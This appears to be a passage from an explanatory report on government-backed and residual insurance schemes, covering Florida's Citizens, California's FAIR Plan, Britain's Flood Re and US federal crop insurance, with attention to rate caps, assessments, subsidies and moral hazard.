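Citizens then grew for several reasons. Ten Florida insurers became insolvent and rates soared (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Citizens' CEO Cerio to Step Down in January*), and homeowners moved to Citizens, where the law limited rate increases. Zawacki (2024), writing for S&P Global, lists these limits as one cause, along with a hostile legal climate, scarce reinsurance and private insurers' reluctance to write more policies in Florida. The limits probably worsened the market's existing problems rather than causing them.

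The legal problem was particular to Florida. Homeowners who won a lawsuit against their insurer could make it pay their lawyer, but an insurer that won could not recover its own legal costs. Homeowners could also sign their claims over to contractors, who then sued. Legislation in 2022 ended both practices for new property policies.

Since 2022, the legislature has also barred homeowners from renewing with Citizens if they receive a private offer that is at most 20% more expensive, according to Axios' *Citizens shed 180,000 insurance policies in Southeast Florida last year* (2026). Before that, customers could decline the offer and stay. An earlier law began raising the cap on rate increases by one percentage point a year, from 10% in 2021 to 15% in 2026. Second homes now face increases of up to 50%.

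Together these changes allowed Citizens to move policies out in bulk. In a process Florida calls depopulation, private insurers approved by the state regulator choose policies from Citizens' books and make offers to the policyholders. Private insurers took over about 199,000 policies in October 2025 alone, according to a Citizens spokesman quoted in News4Jax's *Citizens Insurance no longer Florida's largest property insurer after major policy drop* (2025). Citizens Property Insurance's *Citizens Recommends Rate Cuts for Most Policyholders* (2025) puts the total for the year at more than 546,000.

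| Date | Citizens policies |
|---|---|
| 2012 | about 1.5 million |
| 2019 | about 420,000 |
| October 2023 | 1.42 million |
| End of October 2026 | 216,447 |
| Early December 2026 | 196,000 |

Rabb gives the October 2026 count, and Sczesny (2026) gives the December count in *Citizens CEO Tim Cerio to step down as insurer's policy count falls*. Citizens' market share had fallen to 2% by March 2026.

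Citizens had spent years asking for higher rates, partly to push customers towards private insurers, but in December 2025 its board asked for an average cut of 2.6% (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to *Citizens rates fall as policy count decline drives lower reinsurance demand* (Wells, 2026), the regulator approved larger cuts from July 2026, averaging 8.8% for standard home policies and 5.5% for wind-only policies. These were the first cuts to Citizens' average household rates since 2015.

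The reforms arrived almost together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The 20% rule clearly matters while private prices are close to Citizens' price. In the worked example, it would keep the owner in the private market in the third year, but by the fourth the private offer is 29% more expensive and the owner could return to Citizens. The rule delays the effect of a cap without removing it, and if private prices rise sharply again, it will not keep owners out of Citizens for long. Fewer lawsuits and more than 20 new insurers have kept the price gap small so far.

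The cap also applies to new Citizens customers. The Florida House of Representatives' bill *HB 275* (2026) proposed exempting new policies, which would end the discount for newcomers while still sparing existing customers a sudden increase. The Florida Senate's *SB 1024* (2026), which died in committee in March, would have changed who can join Citizens in certain counties and required yearly price increases there.

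Moving a policy out of Citizens does not remove the hurricane risk from the state. If one of the new private insurers fails after a storm, Florida's guaranty fund pays its unpaid claims and charges the surviving insurers. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025) found in *Insurance Guaranty Funds* that, in states where other insurers have failed, such charges lead sound insurers to limit the coverage they sell in order to diversify, reduce their share of the charges and delay paying them. Florida has therefore exchanged some of the risk of a Citizens assessment for the risk of a guaranty fund assessment, and how well that works will become clear when a major hurricane hits a big city.

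Many homeowners who left Citizens have probably dropped their flood coverage as well, according to Insurance Journal's *Without Citizens Policies, Floridians Likely Dropped Flood Coverage at the Worst Time* (2026). Private insurers generally don't require flood insurance, but Citizens' customers must carry it from 1 January 2027, the last stage of a requirement that began with houses on the mapped floodplain (Newborn, 2026, *Citizens' policyholders will also have to get private flood insurance*).

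### California restricts the private price

Florida's trouble began when Citizens, its public insurer, charged less than private insurers. California held down private insurers' prices, so they turned customers away.

In 1968, the California legislature made every licensed property insurer join a pool, the FAIR Plan, to cover urban districts that insurers had left after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. The California Assembly Insurance Committee's *The California FAIR Plan* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, describes how the state then extended the plan to areas prone to brush fires and, after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, to the whole state. Insurers still own the pool and take its losses in proportion to their market share, and the state does not guarantee it.

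Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get the insurance commissioner's approval before changing rates. Consumer groups can demand a hearing on any household increase above 7%, so insurers have long tended to ask for 6.9%. Under the old rules, an insurer also had to base the catastrophe part of its premium on its average losses over at least 20 years, and it could not include the cost of its reinsurance. That method works well enough when the risk is stable, but when fires are getting worse, the average of the past 20 years falls short of next year's expected loss, and the most exposed houses become unprofitable to insure at any price the insurer is allowed to charge.

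Those houses went to the FAIR Plan. It insured $696bn of property in September 2025, 317% more than four years earlier, according to the California FAIR Plan's *Key Statistics & Data*. The reported growth implies exposure of about $167bn in September 2021 and $458bn in September 2024, a few months before the Los Angeles fires. The number of policies rose from about 240,000 in 2021 to 465,000 in 2024 and 646,000 in 2025.

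The FAIR Plan's rates must by law cover its expected losses. Its premiums came to about $2.66 per $1,000 of coverage in 2021 and $2.77 in 2025, so its price per dollar of coverage barely changed while its total coverage quadrupled. A changing mix of properties could explain part of this, since the state raised the limits on commercial coverage in those years. But the plan itself judged its rates far too low. In September 2025 it requested an average increase of 35.8% and said the old rules would have led it to request 80%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *See where California FAIR Plan seeks home insurance rate hikes*. The plan declined to explain the difference.

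Fire risk doesn't easily explain some of the growth. United Policyholders' *California's FAIR Plan carries growing load as insurers retreat beyond wildfire zones* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found 14% of the plan's policies and 28% of its exposure in mostly urban areas with lower fire risk. An insurer that wanted only to drop its riskiest houses would have kept these. Assessments may have contributed to the wider retreat, since an insurer with a smaller share of the whole market pays less of them. The Assembly committee lists the threat of assessments among the reasons that insurers paused or restricted new business or left, and Stanford's Climate and Energy Policy Program's *Interactive Maps* (2025) mentions the same concern. Nobody has measured this effect for the FAIR Plan, but Abramson and colleagues' findings about guaranty funds make it plausible.

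### The Los Angeles fires and the $1bn charge

The Palisades and Eaton fires broke out on 7 January 2025. The FAIR Plan handled about 5,400 claims from them and paid nearly $3.5bn, almost twice its annual premium income. On 11 February the commissioner let it assess its member insurers for $1bn, its first assessment since a series in the mid-1990s totalling about $260m.

The state and the plan had agreed on how to divide such a bill only the previous July. After the plan has used up its reserves, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds, insurers bear half of the first $1bn assessed for residential claims and half of the first $1bn for commercial claims. With the commissioner's approval, they can recover the other half from their customers through a temporary fee spread over up to two years. They can also ask to pass on to customers the full cost of any assessments above those amounts.

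An insurer with 10% of the market therefore owed about $100m and could recover up to $50m from its policyholders. In the example of the house on the ridge, this cuts the insurer's cost of refusing the house from $100 to $50. Without some such arrangement, the full charge would have fallen on insurers that were already leaving and that the commissioner badly needed to keep. Homeowners outside the FAIR Plan, many of whom live nowhere near a forest, paid for the compromise.

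KQED's *California FAIR Plan Announces 29.1% Rate Hike for Homeowners This Fall* (2026) reports that the plan's total exposure reached $768bn in June 2026, against $200m to $400m in cash. Total exposure overstates the danger, since no fire will burn every insured house in the state, but another fire like those of 2025 would probably mean another assessment. A 2025 law allows a state development bank to issue bonds to pay the plan's claims. This spreads the cost of a bad year over many later ones, as FEMA's Treasury loans do for floods, but somebody still has to repay the bonds.

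### What California changed

California's main reform, the Sustainable Insurance Strategy, took effect at the end of 2024. Insurers can now use catastrophe models, as FEMA does for floods, and can include reinsurance costs in their rates. In return, they commit to writing more policies in high-risk areas, where cover is scarce. The target is for an insurer's market share in those areas to be at least 85% of its statewide share, so a company with 10% of the state's market should have at least 8.5% there. This addresses the weakness of the assessment, because an insurer that refuses every risky house cannot meet its commitment.

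Prices have since risen. *FAIR Plan rate hike adds to California homeowners' insurance strain* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, obtained an emergency increase of 17% in May 2025, which a settlement confirmed in March 2026. The FAIR Plan got an average increase of 29.1% from 15 October 2026, about 13 months after it asked for 35.8%. KQED reports that wildfire premiums will double for some customers in dangerous areas, while some in safer urban neighbourhoods may pay less. A move towards risk-based premiums should have roughly this effect.

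By August 2026, eleven groups of home insurers had committed to stay and expand, according to the California Department of Insurance's *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%* (2026). In October the FAIR Plan recorded its first monthly fall in residential policies, with 17,492 departures and a net loss of 4,951, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). The department partly credits its reforms. The price increase also began that month, but most customers would pay it only from renewal, so it cannot explain much of the fall.

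The reforms may change, because Jane Kim, who succeeds Ricardo Lara as insurance commissioner, plans to review them. During the campaign she proposed a state-run disaster pool. *Jane Kim's plan to remake California insurance draws fire* (Sellers, 2026) reports that her opponent and several people in the industry said the plan would not work financially. The pool would make the state a direct insurer of catastrophes, whereas it now regulates the companies that insure them.

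The FAIR Plan's thin cover has caused disputes. In June 2025 a court ruled that its definition of damage, which required smoke damage to be visible or possible to smell and excluded laboratory tests, was unlawfully narrow. California's insurance department then took action against the plan over smoke claims from the Los Angeles fires. Offering a worse policy can help keep an insurer of last resort small by discouraging customers, but it leaves people who have no alternative with less protection.

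### Homeowners in other states pay too

A large insurer that cannot raise its rates in one state may raise them in others. Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, tested this with insurers' rate filings from 2009 to 2019. They compared the increases insurers said they needed in each state with those regulators approved, and sorted states into three groups by the size of the gap, with California among the strictest.

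The researchers then compared the same insurer's rates across states. After losses in a strict state, the insurer raised rates little there but raised them in lenient states. Losses in lenient states did not lead to similar increases elsewhere. To check that regulation, rather than a difference in risk, was the cause, the researchers also compared neighbouring ZIP codes on either side of state borders, where the weather is nearly the same but the regulators differ. Rates rose more on the lenient side, and only among insurers with large exposure to the distant disaster.

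A $1bn loss in a strict state raises rates in lenient states by 5.2%, according to *How Insurance Regulation Moves Climate Risk Across State Lines*, a web summary of the paper's forthcoming journal version. The same loss in a lenient state raises rates in other lenient states by 0.8%. The 2022 version estimated that rates in strict states would have grown 13 percentage points faster under the other states' rules, and that rates in the other states would have grown 10 points slower without the spillover.

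Oh and colleagues found little sign that large gaps between request and approval arise because insurers exaggerate what they need. Insurers also earned lower profits in the strict states, which fits the explanation that regulators were holding prices down.

A family in Virginia may therefore be paying part of the cost of a Californian wildfire, though no law requires it. Arrow thought competition would destroy a cross-subsidy that nobody was obliged to fund, but this one survived because competition between home insurers is limited. The cross-subsidy still has limits. In the 2022 version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, insurers rarely left strict states, but the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title, reports that the gap between price and risk increases exits. The homeowners those insurers leave behind are natural customers for a residual market.

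Price regulation does not explain every refusal to insure. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) combined wildfire risk data for individual properties with the pricing formulas in insurers' filings. Insurers with crude measures of fire risk charged high prices in dangerous areas or stayed out.

The reason is a winner's curse. If two houses on one road have expected losses of $1,000 and $5,000 a year, an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges $3,000 for each. A rival with a better model charges each house its own expected loss, so it wins the safe one, and the first insurer keeps the dangerous one and loses an average of $2,000 a year. It can only protect itself by charging everyone on the road $5,000 or by leaving. Here a competitor knows more than the insurer, whereas in Akerlof's market the customer did. Better public maps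 of fire risk might bring some insurers back without any change in the rates the state allows.

### The case for holding rates down

Lenders require home insurance, so owners with a mortgage cannot drop it when premiums are high. Oh and colleagues estimate that 95% of mortgaged owners have cover, and note that premiums in the average state cost as much as 60% of what households pay in mortgage interest. A family that bought a house when insurance cost $2,000 a year may be unable to keep the house if insurance rises to $6,000. A cap gives such a family time to adapt or move.

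The uncapped price may also be a poor measure of risk. The same limited competition that lets insurers move losses between states could let them overcharge. In Florida, part of the price reflected the cost of lawsuits rather than hurricane risk. Rates have come down since the legislature dealt with the lawsuits, so Citizens' cap spared its customers the full cost of a problem that turned out to be temporary.

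A cap on premiums is a poor way to help people who cannot afford cover. It saves the most money for owners whose insurance is most underpriced, whether they are rich or poor, and it hides the cost until a disaster. It also weakens the incentive to clear brush or strengthen a roof. Oh and colleagues argue that accurate prices would encourage people to build sturdier houses and move to safer places, but they studied what insurers charge and did not measure how households respond. In both states, the best evidence of changed behaviour is about which insurer households choose and whether insurers are willing to offer cover.

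Brookings' *How is climate change impacting home insurance markets?* points out that more accurate pricing also raises premiums for high-risk owners whom insurers used to pool with low-risk ones. Those owners will press for a cap or for cheaper public coverage, as Floridians did in 2007. Florida later began raising its cap one percentage point a year on a published schedule, which has survived five annual increases. Congress's attempt to charge some flood insurance customers the full price at once lasted less than two years.

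## Flood Re in the United Kingdom

The British Parliament designed Flood Re so that homeowners in safer places would subsidize those in riskier ones. In Florida and California, similar subsidies arose largely as a side effect of frozen rates and post-disaster charges. Under the Water Act 2014, home insurers pay an annual levy that holds down the price of flood cover for the most exposed homes. The scheme is due to end in 2039, when premiums should reflect each home's risk.

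British home policies rarely exclude floods, but before Flood Re opened in April 2016, a home that had already flooded was very hard to insure. Flood Re's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) puts the average quote for such a home at about £4,400 a year. Martin Lennon, the scheme's director of policy, told a UK parliamentary committee in 2025 that this was about 20 times the market average. Fewer than one in ten owners of these homes could get quotes from two or more insurers.

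### How an insurer passes on the flood risk

Flood Re is a reinsurer, so it does not deal directly with householders. They buy an ordinary policy from an insurer, which can either keep the flood risk or pass it ("cede" it) to Flood Re at a fixed price.

That price depends on whether the policy covers the building, the contents or both, and on the home's band for council tax, a local tax that groups homes by value. According to Flood Re's *FAQs*, ceding a combined policy in England from October 2025 cost £192 in the two cheapest bands, A and B, £263 in band D and £1,613 in band H, the most expensive. If the house floods, the insurer settles the claim and Flood Re reimburses all but £250.

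A band D house with a 5% chance each year of a flood that costs £75,000 to repair, roughly the average claim Lennon reported, has an expected loss of £3,750 a year. An insurer that kept the risk would have to charge more than that for flood cover alone, but it can cede the risk for £263, and competition pushes it to pass on most of the saving. If the same house had an expected flood loss of £100 a year, the insurer would keep the risk. Flood Re therefore takes on mainly homes whose expected claims exceed the premiums it receives. The scheme's designers accepted this adverse selection by insurers.

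The levy that covers the shortfall raised £180m a year at the start and £135m a year until March 2025, and it now raises £160m. Lennon estimated that it adds about £8 to a home insurance policy. Ceded policies brought in £65.8m in the year to March 2025, according to Insurance Age's *Flood Re posts 20% policy growth to new record but profits down*, so they provided about a third of the scheme's combined income from premiums and levy. Every home insurer owes the levy, so competition cannot eliminate the cross-subsidy.

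Flood Re's beneficiaries get a normal policy and usually don't know that the scheme is involved, whereas customers of California's FAIR Plan get limited cover from a pool they know is a last resort. Flood Re's approach spares people stigma and a second policy, but it also hides the subsidy, and people who don't know about the subsidy have no reason to prepare for its end. CII's *Flood Re*, an insurance professional body's summary of the scheme's 2024 review, describes a proposal to tell customers when their insurer has ceded their risk to the scheme, and that the scheme ends in 2039.

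### Homes built since 2009

Flood Re does not cover homes built since 1 January 2009. According to CoastAdapt's *Flood Re in the UK*, this exclusion was meant to avoid encouraging unwise building in areas known to flood. The concern was reasonable, since Peralta and Scott found that access to federal flood insurance drew people to flood-prone counties in the United States.

The rule's weakness is that it penalises the buyer, although the developer chooses the site. It deters building only if buyers know about it and offer less for the house. The parliamentary Environmental Audit Committee's *Flood resilience in England* (2025) found that developers had built thousands of homes in flood risk areas after 2009 and had not always met the stricter building standards on which the exclusion relied. In July 2026 an MP told the House of Commons that residents of Ilminster, in Somerset, could not insure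 their homes on the floodplain, although people up the road could. The floods minister, Emma Hardy, replied that the government had no current plans to change the cut-off date.

The scheme also excludes businesses and most leasehold blocks of four or more flats, for reasons that have little to do with moral hazard. Hardy argued against including businesses because the government would then have to levy every business in the country.

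### What a fixed price does to precautions

*Flood insurance in England (2015)*, a working paper published shortly before Flood Re opened, found no formal incentives in the scheme's design to reduce flood risk.

For example, suppose the owner of the band D house could halve the chance of a damaging flood to 2.5% by spending £10,000 on flood barriers and a pump. The expected loss would fall from £3,750 to £1,875 a year, so the equipment would pay for itself in a little over five years. But both figures are far above £263, so the insurer would still cede the house at the same price and the premium would not change. If the owner bears only the £250 that Flood Re does not reimburse, the barriers and pump would save them about £6 a year. The insurer has no more reason than the owner to want the equipment, because it also bears very little of the claim.

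Owners do have other reasons to keep water out, such as avoiding months in rented rooms and the loss of things that money can't replace. German evidence is also somewhat reassuring, including a later study by Hudson and Lisa Berghäuser that tracked households over time, which Hudson describes in *Does insurance encourage people to protect themselves more or less from flooding?* But he warned that the result could change as more people buy insurance because it is the normal thing to do. About 40% of German households had flood cover. In Britain about 80% of households have home insurance, which nearly always includes floods, so the cautious minority that may explain the German result is a much smaller share of the insured.

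Flood Re's main remedy is Build Back Better, introduced in 2022. Householders whose insurers offer it can have up to £10,000 of protective work done during flood repairs, on top of the cost of restoring the house. The work might include raised electrics, a washable kitchen or plastic flooring. Insurers with about 70% of the market have committed to offering Build Back Better.

Take-up of Build Back Better has been modest even though the work is free. Only a third of early claims from Storm Babet in October 2023 used the extra money where the policy included it, according to the IFoA actuaries' conference presentation *UK Flood Insurance next steps (or strokes) toward a post-2039 solution* (2024). The Environmental Audit Committee blamed low awareness and complexity. Flood Re reports that one claim in eight is for a property that has flooded more than once. Price is not the only obstacle,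 and a premium discount would not persuade everyone.

Owners also get this help only after a flood. Those who want to act earlier largely have to pay for the work themselves. The committee heard of households that had spent up to £70,000, and of one in Shrewsbury that had installed every recommended measure and flooded anyway. The government's grant for protective work has stayed at £5,000 since 2009, which the committee considered inadequate.

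A premium discount for protected homes has been under discussion since at least 2021, when the environment department consulted on it. In June 2026 Flood Re was still planning to "seek the ability" to offer one. Hardy acknowledged the following month that insurers could not reward a better-protected house, because they priced by postcode and area. FEMA's Risk Rating 2.0 at least accounts for first-floor height.

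### Ten years of results

The scheme has achieved its first aim of affordable cover. The average quote for a home with a previous flood claim was about £1,316 in March 2026, less than a third of the earlier figure, even though home insurance in general had become more expensive. Every eligible home that Flood Re sampled could get at least five quotes. Some people still miss out. One witness told the Environmental Audit Committee that her insurer was not part of the scheme and that she feared losing cover altogether if she switched.

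Use of the scheme has nearly tripled. The first row below comes from Insurance Age's *Flood Re reports £130m pre-tax profit*, and the other rows come from Flood Re's annual results.

| Year to March | Policies ceded | Levy | Pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 127,326 | £180m | £130m |
| 2024 | 288,567 | £135m | £24m |
| 2025 | 346,200 | £135m | £13.5m |
| 2026 | about 353,000 | £160m | £48.8m |

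Better flood maps explain part of the growth, because they help insurers see which houses to cede to Flood Re. Improvements in forecasting therefore increase the load on the scheme, whereas in California better information might bring some insurers back to fire-prone areas.

Flood Re keeps its profits as a reserve for bad years. Most of its early years were calm, but claims rose to £211.2m in the year of storms Babet and Henk, and the next year's £159.6m was still above average. The claims rate in the year to March 2026 was among the lowest so far. The scheme has not yet faced claims close to its design limit of £3.2bn, which should cover a flood with a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in any year.

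For a flood on that scale, Flood Re relies mostly on private reinsurance, whereas the American flood programme relies mostly on Treasury loans. Insurance Journal reported that the reinsurance programme that began in April 2025 added about £100m a year to Flood Re's costs, even though Flood Re agreed to keep much more of the risk. If losses reached the full £3.2bn, it would now bear about £347m itself, up from about £130m. In March 2026 it had £1,075m of cash and investments to meet such losses. Lennon said £3.2bn was close to the most that reinsurers would currently sell.

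Ministers also cap Flood Re's annual accounting loss, because its losses count towards government borrowing. They raised the cap from £100m to £250m in 2025. So levy payers and reinsurers have carried the cost so far, and Flood Re has no debt like FEMA's for later policyholders to repay.

### The subsidy reaches the largest houses

Council tax bands were a rough way to target help to people who needed it. Bands G and H contain less than 4% of British homes but account for about 20% of claims on the scheme. In three of the last four years, Flood Re spent more on repairing them than on the 45% or so of homes in bands A and B. Hardy told the Commons that a riverside property with few flood defences cost the scheme more than £3m in 2025. The claim covered a swimming pool, a quad garage, a music room and an outdoor padel court.

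Flood Re's effect on house prices has spread the benefit in a similar way. Garbarino, Guin and Lee (2022) studied records of property sales and floods in England in *The effects of subsidised flood insurance on real estate markets*, a Bank of England working paper. They found that Flood Re raised both the prices and the sales of flood-prone homes, and that the price rise fully offset the direct fall that flooding causes. High-income areas and expensive homes gained most. Much of the subsidy went to whoever owned the house when the scheme began. Later buyers paid for cheap insurance in the purchase price, and they will lose money if the subsidy ends.

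Flood Re began to correct this in October 2025, when it raised band H premiums to the legal maximum. Bands F and G followed in April 2026. The maximum rises only with inflation, so larger increases need a change in the rules.

In July 2026 Flood Re (2026) announced a wider package with the government's support. From April 2027, the price of ceding a contents-only policy in bands A and B will fall from £52 to £25. Flood Re will also pilot Flood Performance Certificates, which will rate how well a house resists floods, much as energy certificates rate insulation. It will offer premium discounts to households that obtain a certificate or complete an equivalent self-assessment.

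A cap on the claims that insurers can pass on to Flood Re, due in April 2028, is the change most likely to affect precautions. Insurers will have to pay anything above the cap or buy their own reinsurance for it. With a £500,000 cap, the insurer of Hardy's riverside house would have had to cover £2.5m, and would probably have asked about flood barriers before renewing the policy. Brokers quoted in *Luxury Home Insurance Payouts Under Threat From UK Flood Reforms* (Rudgard, 2026) expect pumps and barriers to start affecting premiums for this reason, but also expect cover for expensive homes to become harder to find. The cap will be lower for insurers that don't offer Build Back Better. Claims on ordinary homes will rarely reach the cap, so the incentive to protect them depends on the certificates and discounts.

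Some MPs objected to pricing by house value. One warned that premiums could turn into a property tax, and another asked about pensioners with valuable homes and small incomes. A council tax band measures neither flood risk nor ability to pay, and it is based on valuations that are about 30 years old.

### Whether the scheme can end in 2039

The exit plan assumes that by 2039 flood risk will have fallen far enough for most people to afford the full price of insurance. Mark Shepherd of the Association of British Insurers told the Environmental Audit Committee in 2025 that the industry was in a worse position on risk than before Flood Re, because of climate change and continued building in risky places. The committee concluded that the country was not on track, and noted that the government's own evidence supported this conclusion. About 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding.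 The Environment Agency expects the number at highest risk from rivers and the sea to rise by 90% by the 2080s.

The £160m levy works out to about £450 a year for each of the 353,000 ceded policies. If the levy stopped and nothing else changed, the average premium on those policies would have to rise by roughly that much. The increase would vary widely between homes and would be more than £3,000 for a house like the one in the example.

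Flood Re says an affordable exit remains possible if the country adapts faster. Its *Transition Plan* concedes that this depends mostly on things outside Flood Re's control, including flood defences, drainage and planning decisions. In October 2026 Flood Re announced plans to turn its BeFloodReady service into a national platform for protecting individual homes (Hughes 2026, *Flood Re prepares for 2039 exit with resilience platform*). The government points to £10.5bn of spending on flood protection over ten years, and its July 2026 reforms kept the 2039 exit date.

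The subsidy's 2039 end date is already affecting the housing market. A 25-year mortgage taken out in 2026 runs until 2051, twelve years after the subsidy ends, and the committee found that major lenders were restricting loans on properties they judged at high risk of flooding. The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, wants a public decision on the scheme's future within five years, according to Bloomberg's *UK flood reinsurance's unclear future poses housing risk* (2026).

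MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee asked the government to start designing a successor, a "Flood Re 2.0" that would reward protected homes and support poorer households. Shepherd accepted that on the present path there was probably no alternative, but he did not want to let the government "off the hook" by promising one. He worried about the state's own moral hazard, since ministers have less reason to spend on preventing floods if they know a levy will keep paying for the damage. The opposite danger is that nobody believes in the deadline. Hundreds of thousands of households will face large premium increases just as the government has to decide, and the helper in Buchanan's model would give in, as Congress did in 2014 when expectations had built up over far fewer years. Some kind of successor looks more likely than ending the scheme outright.

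Permanent schemes have difficulties too. France's national disaster scheme has no end date and adds a surcharge to insurance policies nationwide. As losses grew, the surcharge rose from 12% to 20% in January 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *How the UK Is Keeping Flood Insurance Affordable* (2026).

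## Federal crop insurance

American farmers can go without crop insurance, so Congress pays part of everyone's premium to attract the safer ones. Flood Re, by contrast, can overcharge safe households to help risky ones because every British home insurer must pay its levy. The US government paid about 66% of total crop insurance premiums in 2026, or $15bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2026). The programme insured $209bn of crops and livestock that year, almost twice as much as in 2017.

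### How a policy works

Private companies sell the policies and settle the claims. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates the policies and sets the premiums, so every company quotes a farmer the same price. A company must accept every eligible farmer in the states where it operates (Rosch 2021, *Federal Crop Insurance*). Companies compete mainly for the agents who bring in the farmers.

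USDA sets premiums to match claims over the long run and adds nothing for the cost of selling policies. It pays the insurance companies separately for selling them, usually 12% to 22% of the premium in 2020. It also reinsures the companies, and can borrow from the Treasury after a widespread drought. The companies choose which policies to pass on to USDA and generally pass on the riskiest, much as British insurers pass on to Flood Re the houses most likely to flood. They share the gains and losses with USDA on the policies they keep, which gives them a reason to check claims.

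A farm's expected yield is the average of its past harvests, usually over four to ten years. The farmer picks a coverage level, typically between 50% and 85%. If the farm averages 100 bushels of corn an acre and the farmer picks 75%, the policy guarantees 75 bushels an acre. If the farm harvests only 65, the policy pays for the missing 10 at a price that USDA takes from the futures market before planting. The most popular kind of policy also pays when a fall in the crop's price reduces the farmer's revenue.

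### Buying the safer farmers

Private companies tried to sell broad crop cover in 1899, 1919 and 1922 and failed each time. Congress created a public programme in 1938, at first only for wheat. USDA based its early premiums largely on county averages and calculated them late. *Climate, Insurance, and Crop Yield* (Bhandari and Miao, 2025) recounts that farmers whose crops looked good cancelled their applications, which left USDA insuring the others. Congress abolished the programme in 1943 because it lost money every year and few farmers joined, then revived it two years later.

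The same problem persisted for decades. GAO reported in 1993 that USDA lacked the farm-level information to tell high-risk farmers from low-risk ones and might be charging them similar premiums. Congress meanwhile kept approving disaster aid, which gave farmers another reason not to buy insurance. It responded by raising the subsidy in 1980, 1994 and 2000.

| Reform | Government's share of premium | Farmland insured | Extra subsidy per acre added |
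|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Up to 30% | Under 40% of eligible acres by 1994 | $3.31 |
| 1994 | 100% for minimal cover, higher rates for the rest | Over 80% in 1995, when farmers in other support programmes had to insure | $10.51 |
| 2000 | Almost 60% on average by 2004 | About 80% by 2004 | About $26 |

These figures come from Dismukes and Glauber (2005), *Why Hasn't Crop Insurance Eliminated Disaster Assistance?*, and the last column is in 2000 dollars. The cost per added acre rose steeply because a higher subsidy also goes to all the land farmers already insure.

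A subsidy would have kept all three customers from the first section in one pool, despite their different expected losses of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000. If the government pays half of a $2,000 premium, each customer pays $1,000 and all three stay. The $6,000 in premiums, half of it from taxpayers, then matches expected claims. But the riskiest customer pays $1,000 for $3,000 of expected claims, while the safest only breaks even.

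Compulsory enrolment also achieved high participation, at a much lower cost per acre. But over half the land insured in 1995 had only the free minimal cover, which pays nothing until half the crop is lost. Farmers disliked the requirement, and Congress dropped it after one year. The Agricultural Risk Protection Act of 2000 relied entirely on incentives instead. The share of insured land with coverage of 70% or more rose from about 9% in 1998 to about 60% in 2004.

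Babcock and Hart report that farmers insured 42% of corn land in 1989 and 77% in 2004. Over the same period, the insured share of cotton land rose from 32% to 89%. By 2019 farmers insured more than 90% of the land under both crops.

The programme's finances improved as well. The usual measure is the loss ratio, which is claims divided by total premiums, including the government's share. Bhandari and Miao note that it was often above 1 before the mid-1990s. It was 2.19 in 1993, when floods ruined much of the Midwest's harvest. Rosch reports that it was below 1 in most of the decade to 2021. In 2023 it was 0.87. Broad participation and better farm records probably helped. But the government paid about 63% of premiums in 2023, so farmers received roughly $2.35 in claims for each dollar they paid.

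Congress raised the subsidies again in July 2025. For a policy on a single field or group of fields, the government's share rose from 55% to 60% at the 75% coverage level, and from 38% to 41% at the 85% level. Turner and Arita (2025), in *OBBB Premium Subsidy Increases in Basic, Optional, and Enterprise Units*, estimated that the changes would add up to $460m a year, or 4.8%, if farmers kept buying the same cover. That implies subsidies of about $9.6bn in 2024, so the 2026 total was more than 50% higher. Crop prices, extra acreage and more generous cover must account for most of the increase.

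Critics have proposed capping the subsidies or limiting them by income. A Mercatus Center study of the 1980, 1994 and 2000 reforms attributes the subsidy increases, at least implicitly, to a coalition of farm and insurance lobbies, which both benefited, as did banks that lend to farmers.

A percentage subsidy shrinks the difference in price between insuring safe and risky land, which a flat payment would not do. In 2004 a standard policy cost about $18 per $100 of coverage in Texas and $4 in Iowa before the subsidy. With a 59% subsidy, farmers paid about $7.40 and $1.60, so a $14 difference in premiums fell to less than $6. The subsidy also shrinks the reward for precautions. USDA charges less to insure irrigated fields, but if irrigation cuts the premium by $10 an acre, a farmer with a 60% subsidy saves $4 and the Treasury saves the other $6.

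### Do insured farmers take less care?

Insurance can lead a farmer to use more chemicals or fewer, depending on how the chemical affects the harvest in a bad year. Suppose the farm with a guarantee of 75 bushels has a drought one year in five that cuts its harvest to 60. A fungicide that saves 10 bushels every year is worth 10 bushels on average to an uninsured farmer. It is worth only 8 to an insured one, because in a drought the policy covers the shortfall below 75 bushels with or without the fungicide. Now suppose that extra fertiliser adds 10 bushels in a normal year but reduces the harvest by 10 in a drought. Its average value is 6 bushels without insurance and 8 with it.

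The early studies found that insured farmers used more chemicals in some cases and fewer in others. Horowitz and Lichtenberg (1993), in *Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Chemical Use in Agriculture*, compared Midwestern corn farmers with and without insurance. The insured farmers used 19% more nitrogen an acre, spent 21% more on pesticides and treated 63% more land with insecticide. Smith and Goodwin (1996), in *Crop Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Agricultural Chemical Use*, found that among Kansas farmers who grew wheat without irrigation, the insured ones used fewer chemicals.

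Both could be right, since the crops and climates differ. But Smith and Goodwin also argued that farmers choose their insurance and their chemicals together. A farmer with heavy debts might buy both insurance and more pesticide out of caution, and in a simple comparison the insurance would appear to cause the extra spraying. Phillips tried to allow for this in *Essays on the Impact of Crop Insurance on Chemical and Fertilizer Use*, a dissertation that Goodwin supervised, and found no significant increase in chemical use on corn and soybeans.

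Later researchers looked at harvests instead, which reflect all of a farmer's choices, including seed, planting date and land. Annan and Schlenker (2015), in *Federal Crop Insurance and the Disincentive to Adapt to Extreme Heat*, combined county corn and soybean yields from 1989 to 2013 with the share of land insured and found that extreme heat did significantly more damage to insured crops. They concluded that insured farmers have little reason to pay for protection against heat.

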